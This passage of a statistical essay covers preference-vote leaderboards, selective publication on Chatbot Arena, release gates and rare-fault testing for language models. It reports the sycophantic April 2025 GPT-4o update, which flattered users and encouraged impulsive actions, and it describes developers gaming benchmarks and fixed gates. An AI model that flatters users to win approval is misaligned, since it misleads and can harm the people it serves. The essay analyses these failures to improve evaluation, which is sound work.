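$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{n}}{n} = \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n}}$$

| Votes | Interval for the win rate | Excess of wins that is just significant | Share of votes to delete |
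|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 62 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 196 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 points | 620 | 0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | 1,960 | 0.2% |

As the confidence interval narrows, smaller leads become significant, and removing fewer votes can reverse them. The interval accounts for chance variation in the votes, but not for someone choosing which votes to remove. Random deletion removes both wins and losses, and on all the other datasets that Huang and colleagues tested, removing a random 1% of votes never changed the leader.

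Reporting deletions as a share of the whole dataset also makes rankings look more fragile than they are. With 57,477 votes and 64 models, the average model took part in about 1,800 votes. Every vote that Huang and colleagues deleted involved at least one of the models that changed places. When they first removed all votes on the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63 votes to dislodge the leader. Those 63 votes are 0.1% of the dataset but 3.5% of an average model's votes.

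Both groups also tested rankings that take intervals into account. If models with overlapping intervals can share first place, deleting 29 Chatbot Arena votes brings another model into the leading group. This is a fairly small change, because some model is likely to be close to the cut-off wherever it falls. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbours had to finish with an interval entirely above the other's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, 12 flips were enough for the models in 22nd and 23rd place. Twelve flips change the difference between wins and losses by only 24, which can separate two standard 95% intervals only if the models have at most a few hundred votes each. The result therefore has little bearing on models with thousands of votes.

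Real errors and manipulation are dangerous in practice because they don't have to be random. Huang and colleagues cite work in which attackers changed the top rankings by adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million. They also cite a case study of careless voting in which replacing 10% of votes with coin flips (a flip rate of about 0.05) moved two models by up to five places.

### Private tests and selective publication

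A developer can also influence a ranking by choosing which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models. They found that some developers tested several versions of a model under anonymous names and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 such variants on the main site before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking.

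Reporting only the best of several scores biases it upwards, even if each score is unbiased. Suppose a developer enters N identical variants. Their scores differ only by luck, and publishing the highest means publishing the luckiest. If each score has a normal error with standard error s, the highest exceeds the true score by an average of

$$c_N \times s$$

where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For a model facing roughly equal opponents, s is about 347/√n Elo points after n votes:

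| Identical variants | c_N | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

The usual 95% interval doesn't correct for picking the best score among several variants. With 27 identical variants and independent errors, the interval around the best score has about a 50% chance of lying entirely above the true score, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

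To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same Cohere vision model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score's interval extends about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary sampling error, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit from it. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it is probably real.

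Real variants differ in quality, so luck accounts for less of the winner's lead. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 3,000 votes. On average, the highest observed score will be about 42 points above the group's mean, with about 38 of those points due to higher quality and 4 due to luck. Singh and colleagues didn't have access to the private scores of Meta's variants, so they couldn't calculate how much selection raised Llama 4's score.

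### The operators' reply

Arena disputed the size of the effect. Its own simulation put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, although their paper gives two incompatible figures: about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that these gains depend entirely on how different the researchers assumed the variants would be. They also argue that finding a truly better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark. Choosing the highest score does create a bias, as Singh and colleagues say, but the operators are right to separate real differences from luck.

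Fresh votes dilute the bias slowly if the old votes stay in the calculation, although the operators also argued that fresh votes soon remove it. A 13-point inflation from 3,000 votes falls to about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and 6.5 after 3,000. Leaving out the votes that guided the choice would remove the bias at once.

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Its September 2025 policy applies a similar label to every model tested before release, until the model has "enough fresh votes", but does not give a number. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. On fairness, Arena said that any developer could use private testing, subject to capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March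 2024.

Another disagreement is about what the votes reward. In a statement reported by The Decoder, the operators called it positive if testing helps developers fit models to millions of people's preferences. But a statistically sound score can still mislead. In April 2025, LMArena said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer. More votes would have measured that version more precisely without showing how the standard release compared. LMArena added the standard version to the site and changed its rules.

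Singh and colleagues tested how far training on Arena data can raise performance on similar questions. They trained three versions of a Cohere model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples drawn from Arena conversations. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, their win rates against a small Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure gains in human votes. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on one kind of prompt without becoming more knowledgeable.

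Even honest votes can become outdated. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model that leaves early keeps a score based on the older mix, which may understate how well a multilingual model would do now. Removing a model's votes altogether can also change other models' ranks. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its 6.2% of the votes from the Chatbot Arena dataset, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Chance can explain some of these changes, but some may occur because a single score per model doesn't fit all the match-ups.

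### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how favourable user feedback outweighed testers' doubts about releasing an update to GPT-4o. The update made ChatGPT too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

User feedback entered the process twice, first during training, when OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks rate one response instead of comparing two, but they also record what users like. The update included other changes, involving memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours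 agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the new model with a small number of users. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that users liked the update. But the test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. A model that has learned to get approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good for the user.

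Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no release test for it, and its other automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

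The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published neither the size of the A/B test nor an uncertainty interval, so outsiders can't rule out sampling error. But its explanation suggests that the test accurately measured the wrong thing. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If users did like the new answers at first, a larger test would have made the case for launching look stronger. A longer test or a separate measure of sycophancy might have helped.

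An overall win rate can also hide a serious problem in a small share of conversations. Suppose users prefer a new model in 56% of ordinary conversations but never in the 2% where they need careful personal advice. The overall win rate is still 0.98 × 56%, or about 55%. Sycophancy is harder to detect, because users may vote for the bad advice they receive.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users opt in to trying models early. It promised to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations. In the first post, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. These commitments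 address the validity of the evidence more than its precision. Neither post sets a minimum sample size for an A/B test or a number of sycophantic answers that would block a launch.

### Reading a published win rate

Developers also publish win rates when they announce a model, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The voters in that case were early users of a coding tool. Even if the win rate has a narrow interval, a reader can't tell from it whether those users resemble other customers, or whether they saw several candidate models before Anthropic chose one. To judge the figure, a reader would need a description of the test as well as the number of votes.

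### How far these cases generalise

Researchers can repeat the ranking studies on public votes, but the accounts of what developers and operators did rely heavily on interested parties. Cohere competes in the ranking that its researchers criticised, the operators were defending their own site, and OpenAI investigated its own decision. We also know about the GPT-4o case because the failure was conspicuous. Nobody writes such reports about releases in which user votes gave good guidance or failures went unnoticed.

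The cases show how preference votes can mislead, but not how often they do. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of them and the only failure, the observed failure rate is one in five. Even if the five were a random sample of releases, a 95% interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to about 72%.

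## Turning the statistics into go/no-go thresholds

A developer with an interval for a flip rate or a win rate still has to decide whether the result is good enough. A gate is a rule, fixed in advance, that maps every possible result to go, no-go or collect more labels. The rule's threshold, or bar, should depend on the consequences of a wrong decision.

### Costs set the threshold

Let G be the gain if the developer goes ahead and is right, and L the loss if the developer goes ahead and is wrong, both compared with not going ahead. If p is the probability of being right, going ahead brings an average of pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

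$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, going ahead is justified when the probability of a gain is above 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if the loss is nine times the gain, and to 99% if it is 99 times the gain. Training on poor labels mostly wastes computing time, because the developer can discard the model, but releasing a bad model can harm users. The same developer may therefore reasonably train when the probability is 40% and refuse to release when it is 90%.

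Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. The evidence must lower the developer's initial odds that the model is unsafe to one over the cost ratio. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds start even, the test result must be 100 times less likely for an unsafe model than for a safe one. If the odds start at one to ten, a factor of ten is enough.

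A 95% confidence interval does not give p directly, because p also depends on what the developer believed before the test. But if every win rate seemed equally likely beforehand, p is at least about 97.5% when the whole interval lies above the bar. By the formula, requiring the whole interval to lie above the bar suits a developer whose loss from a wrong go would be 39 times the gain from a right one. A developer with a smaller ratio of loss to gain can use a lower confidence level.

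### Bounds and the third decision

Some gates compare the estimated win rate with the bar. A model whose true win rate is exactly at the bar then passes about half the time, however many votes the developer collects. Small tests are also easier to pass by luck. A new model that is only as good as the old one has an 18% chance of winning at least 55 of 100 votes, but less than a 0.1% chance of winning at least 550 of 1,000. Comparing the lower end of the interval with the bar removes this advantage of small tests, because their intervals are wider.

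The developer goes ahead if the whole interval is above the bar and stops if the whole interval is below it. If the interval contains the bar, the votes are inconclusive, but a gate with only two outcomes would have to record a pass or a failure. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which tests a small language model whose output needs outside approval, uses a rule with three outcomes. The rule is based on one-sided 95% upper and lower bounds on the rate of false releases.

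*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for chatbots that answer from a client's documents. The gate estimates the probability that a new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points below the old version's. It blocks the new version if this probability is at least 80%. In its stricter setting, it sends the version to a human reviewer if the probability is between 40% and 80%, and promotes it if the probability is below 40%. A fourth outcome, "not evaluable", keeps missing data from counting as a pass.

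Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of several test sizes. The new version was truly five points worse, unchanged or five points better. A naive gate promoted it if its observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's:

| Items per version | Worse version promoted, naive gate | Worse version promoted, strict gate | Unchanged version promoted, strict gate | Better version promoted, strict gate |
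|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 70.0% | 95.9% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |

The strict gate does better than the naive one but still promotes more than a fifth of the worse versions, because it accepts a risk of up to 40%. That threshold makes sense only if a wrong promotion does at most 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good, yet Zeloni and colleagues contrast a production incident with some wasted consultant time. If the harm were 19 times the benefit, the gate should promote only when the risk is below 5%. A normal approximation, which closely reproduces the simulated figures for 200 items, suggests that the gate would then promote 1% to 2% of the worse versions, but only about 22% of the unchanged ones.

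Better use of the same items would help. The gate treats the two versions' results as independent, although both versions answer the same questions. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question instead. If the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but the formula beside it gives one half.)

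A "collect more labels" outcome needs a limit, because otherwise the developer can keep buying votes until the result looks good. The gate should set the maximum number of votes, how many times the developer may check the results, and what happens if the developer reaches the limit without an answer. For a release, the usual default is to keep the old model. If the problem comes from close calls or a bias the labelers share, the developer needs a different kind of label, such as expert judgments.

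### Published bars and their grounds

Four bars that developers might borrow have quite different origins:

| Bar | Decision | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|
| κ above 0.6 | Accept a set of labels | General acceptance |
| Accuracy of about 90% | Use a reward model in training | Common practice |
| Win rate above 70% | Claim a reliable improvement | Power analysis for 100 comparisons |
| 2.63/δ² votes, with δ from a pilot | Decide whether a test is affordable | Formula for 5% false positives and 90% power |

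The thresholds for κ and accuracy are conventions. The other two are calculated, but from error rates that are also conventions. None of the four comes from comparing how models above and below the threshold turned out.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that a κ above 0.6 is generally considered acceptable. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats such cut-offs as conventions and says that agreement depends on context. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of labelled sentences from US court decisions, cites thresholds of 0.67 for language datasets and 0.70 for legal ones. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) calls anything over 0.6 "almost perfect" but then describes its own κ of 0.68 as "substantial", which is Landis and Koch's term for that level.

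*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls around 90% accuracy "a common working bar" for a reward model used in training, but cites no study for it. The paper tested how well 27 AI judges could tell whether software agents had completed tasks on a computer. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of 1,019 cases with human labels. Its 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%, so we can't tell from these data whether it meets the bar. On a subset of 284 hard cases it scored 69.7%, no better than a judge that always answered "failed".

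The same threshold makes little sense for a reward model tested on noisy preference labels, because if 16% of the labels are wrong (ε = 0.16), even a perfect model would score only 84%.

In *SFT-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) set the 70% bar for a system that finds themes in interview transcripts, with GPT-4o choosing between its themes and a baseline's. Their power analysis indicated that 100 comparisons could reliably detect a true win rate of about 70%, so they required an observed win rate above 70%. But the observed win rate needed for significance is lower than the true win rate a test can reliably detect. In a single one-sided test, 59 wins in 100 are enough. Requiring 71 wins rejects a system with a true win rate of 70% more than half of the time, although the test was large enough to detect it. The bar also depends on the number of comparisons, and the same reasoning with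 1,000 would put it near 55%. Neither threshold reflects how large an improvement has to be to matter.

Lee's pilot rule is only for deciding whether a full test is worth running. The margin from a small pilot is too uncertain to set the size of that test. If the formula gives more votes than the developer can collect, Lee advises using a curated set of prompts or reporting the comparison as underpowered. Reporting it as underpowered is a form of the third decision, because it does not treat the two models as equal.

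Experiments that flip labels and then train models come closest to evidence about outcomes, but the losses vary too much between studies to support a cut-off.

### Deciding whether to train

In an invented example, a developer has 20,000 preference pairs from 40 annotators, each of whom labelled 500. Second annotators relabelled 500 of the pairs and agreed with the original labels on 73%. A full training run would cost $20,000, and a successful one would bring a net gain of $60,000. The threshold probability of success is therefore 20/(20 + 60), or 25%.

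The agreement rate gives κ = 0.46, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.54. If errors are independent and equally common for all annotators, ε is between 0.13 and 0.19. Under the same assumptions, a noisy pair carries about κ times as much information as a clean one, so the dataset is equivalent to between 7,600 and 10,800 clean pairs. Suppose the developer's earlier projects needed about 6,000 clean pairs to produce a useful improvement. The minimum acceptable κ is then 0.30, which corresponds to ε = 0.23, and the whole interval for κ is above that minimum.

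This interval accounts only for chance in which 500 pairs the second annotators saw. If annotators can't recognise the correct answer for many of the pairs they disagree on, the same κ is compatible with a flip rate of 0.27, which fails the threshold. The developer therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on converting κ to ε.

In the annotator audit, all 40 annotators label 28 gold items, and the developer flags anyone who misses four or more. Six fail, whereas about two would fail by chance if everyone were careful. Removing those six leaves 17,000 pairs. Annotators agree on 77% of the roughly 360 double-labelled pairs that involve none of the six, so κ rises to 0.54, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.63. The developer used gold items to decide whom to remove, so this rise isn't an automatic result of deleting disagreements.

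The audit has raised κ without adding information. The full dataset was equivalent to about 20,000 × 0.46 = 9,200 clean pairs, and the smaller one to about 17,000 × 0.54, also roughly 9,200. When every label has equal weight, adding a small group's labels helps if the group's 1 − 2ε is more than half the average for everyone else. The six flagged annotators are close to that threshold. The developer removes them anyway because careless annotators may have habits, such as choosing the longer response, that averaging would not cancel.

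A small training pilot tests the labels more directly. The developer trains on 5,000 of the remaining pairs and compares the trained model with the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Each prompt gets one vote, from someone who labelled none of the training data. The trained model wins 540 times, or 54%, with an interval of 51% to 57%. Longer answers could explain these wins, so the developer also checks the 400 prompts where the two responses were similar in length. The trained model wins 212 of those, or 53%, with an interval of 48% to 58%.

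If all win rates seemed equally likely beforehand, there is about an 88% chance that the trained model is better on the prompts in the equal-length comparison. That is far above the 25% this decision requires, even with a generous allowance for differences between the pilot and the full run, so the developer trains on the 17,000 pairs. By the usual 95% standard, the comparison would be inconclusive and the developer should collect more votes.

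### Deciding whether to release

The finished model then wins 560 of 1,000 votes against the current one, so the interval for its win rate runs from about 53% to 59%. If the release rule requires the new model to be better at all, the threshold is 50% and the model passes. If switching models is costly and the developer requires a 55% win rate, the result is inconclusive. Correcting for flips doesn't settle it, because if the voters' flip rate is 0.16, the interval for the error-free win rate runs from 54% to 63%, which still includes 55%.

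With no prior expectation, the recorded votes give a probability of about 74% that the win rate is above 55%. If the developer's past candidates had true win rates centred on 50% with a standard deviation of three points, using that record as the prior lowers the probability to 42%. A developer who would lose three times as much from a wrong release as they would gain from a right one needs a probability of at least 75%, and so shouldn't release the model on either estimate.

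More votes could help, but the developer would need many more. If the true win rate is 56%, it takes about 9,500 votes for a 50% chance that the whole interval lies above 55%, and about 26,000 for a 90% chance. Whether they are worth buying depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the true win rate were 54%, a go decision would be wrong under this rule, but probably not disastrous. When the result is this close to the threshold, price or speed may be a better basis for the decision than another 25,000 votes.

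#### When errors cluster in one category

The verdict can reverse if the mistakes are concentrated where they do the most harm. Suppose 5% of the training pairs are medical questions and annotators mislabel 45% of those. Only about 25 of the 500 double-labelled pairs would be medical, too few to reveal the problem. If the two annotators agree on 13 of those 25, the interval for agreement runs from about 32% to 72%. Measuring agreement to within five percentage points takes about 385 medical pairs.

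The same annotators would also hide the problem in a release test. If the new model's true win rate on medical questions is 30%, a flip rate of 0.45 raises the expected measured rate to 48%. With 100 medical votes, the interval around 48% runs from 38% to 58%, which includes 50% and so doesn't show that the new model is worse. If doctors with a flip rate of 0.05 voted instead, the expected result would be 32%, with an interval from 23% to 41%. That whole interval is below 50%, so the result is a clear no-go for medical use, even though the overall win rate is still 56%. The developer could hold back the release or keep sending medical questions to the old model.

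The accuracy of AI judges also varies by subject. Zeloni and colleagues tested GPT-4o on whether answers were faithful to their source documents, using 100 examples from each of 12 datasets. It scored a faithful answer above an unfaithful one 88% of the time on one set of expert questions and 62% on legal contracts, compared with 50% for guessing. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored only 60% overall, even though every reply had the right format and a plausible explanation. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require a new check of the judge in every client's field, with at least 100 labelled cases for important decisions. That minimum looks low, since 300 cases weren't enough to distinguish the cheaper model from guessing in their own trial, but they also require the developer to set limits on the lower end and width of the uncertainty interval.

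#### When there are ten gates

Ten gates can make a release too easy or too hard, depending on how the developer combines them. If passing any one is enough, a model exactly as good as the old one on all ten has about a 22% chance of passing at least one, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by setting each lower bound 2.81 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.96. For 560 wins in 1,000, the lower bound drops from 52.9% to 51.6%, which still passes a 50% bar. For 540 wins, it drops from 50.9% to 49.6%, so the developer would need to collect more votes instead of releasing. Yi and colleagues used Holm's version of this correction because they had several conditions.

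If the model has to pass all ten gates, no such correction is necessary, because a model that truly fails one requirement can get through only if the test at that gate wrongly passes it. But good models fail more often. If each gate has 90% power and the tests are independent, a model that meets every requirement will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Raising this to 90% takes about 99% power at each gate, and roughly 1.7 times as many votes.

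#### When training uses a robust loss

A noise-robust loss can change the decision to train. If the pilot using plain DPO had come close to a tie, the developer could have repeated it with the sigmoid loss before buying more labels. A go decision would then apply only to training with that loss. A pilot is still necessary because robust losses can make errors that follow a pattern worse.

A result of 560 wins in 1,000 votes gives the same interval and release verdict for any training loss, unless the developer used those votes to choose the loss. If four losses produce equally good models and the developer reports the best of four separate 1,000-vote tests, the reported result is too high by about 1.6 percentage points on average. A new test of the chosen model removes this bias.

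### Rare severe faults

Average preference is almost useless for finding rare faults. Suppose the new model gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, and voters always notice and vote against it. Its win rate falls from 56% to 55.994%, a change that would take hundreds of millions of votes to detect.

The developer has to count the faults themselves, and even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

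$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a fault, the fault rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 faults a day at a million daily conversations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn a failure rate into an expected number of failures, but calls it a first approximation because real failures may be related. To show that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without one.

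A clean record is better evidence against common faults than against rare ones. By Kaur's figures, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of almost 14, but reduce the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only 1.3. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, distinguishing a 1% harm rate from 0.5% takes 915 clean prompts, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes over 92,000.

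The 3/n rule also assumes that whoever checks the responses catches every fault. If a checker catches a share s of them, the bound becomes 3/(sn). In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o caught 69% of failed tasks overall and 17% of those in the hard subset. If a judge like this found no faults in 1,000 responses, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4% for ordinary faults and 1.7% for well-disguised ones. Adding more judges may not help much, because the judges tended to accept the same failures. A majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge.

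The interval depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts. The interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The share of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters to users, is therefore unknown. Prompts written from the same template are not independent trials either, and treating them as independent makes the upper bound too low.

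Searching for faults can be much more efficient than waiting for them. In an illustration by Kaur, a team of testers would provoke the fault in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. However, the developer has to know both percentages, and can estimate the first by having the team attack a model known to have the fault. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures the small probability of a harmful answer to each test query and uses these probabilities to predict the largest one among the far more numerous queries after release.

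A release rule needs a separate gate for severe faults, with its own tolerance and trials. No win rate should offset a failure at that gate. In Zeloni and colleagues' system, one leak of personal data blocks a release whatever the average score.

### Gaming a fixed gate

A serious objection to fixed gates is that people who know the threshold will aim for it. A team that needs a κ of 0.6 can leave out the hard pairs, or write guidelines that make annotators agree on the wrong answer. A team that needs a significant win can keep testing new versions until one passes. If five versions are all exactly as good as the old model, there is about a 12% chance that at least one passes a gate with a 2.5% false-positive rate.

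Having no fixed gate makes this problem worse because the team can choose the standard after seeing the results. In *Beyond Training*, for example, κ fell above or below 0.6 depending on the weighting. The instructions to raters had specified the weighting before anyone compared the ratings, which ruled out picking the most flattering figure afterwards, but the sample was still small, at seven items.

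Kaur recommends publishing the harm categories, sampling method and decision criteria before the test, and having independent bodies keep the test prompts secret. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* sealed its decision rule after an independent review had led to changes and before any data existed. For preference votes, the developer should also decide in advance how ties count, which categories have their own gates and how many attempts a team may make. Each attempt needs new prompts and, if possible, new voters, because a team that has seen the old results can tune the next version to them.

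Fresh data doesn't prevent every kind of gaming. A model trained to flatter will probably appeal to new voters as much as to the old ones, so the gate must include a measure that flattery can't improve, such as factual accuracy. Rules fixed in advance can also miss unforeseen problems. It would be reasonable to let testers stop a release for reasons outside the gate, as OpenAI's testers could have done with GPT-4o, but not to let anyone turn a no-go into a go without a new test.
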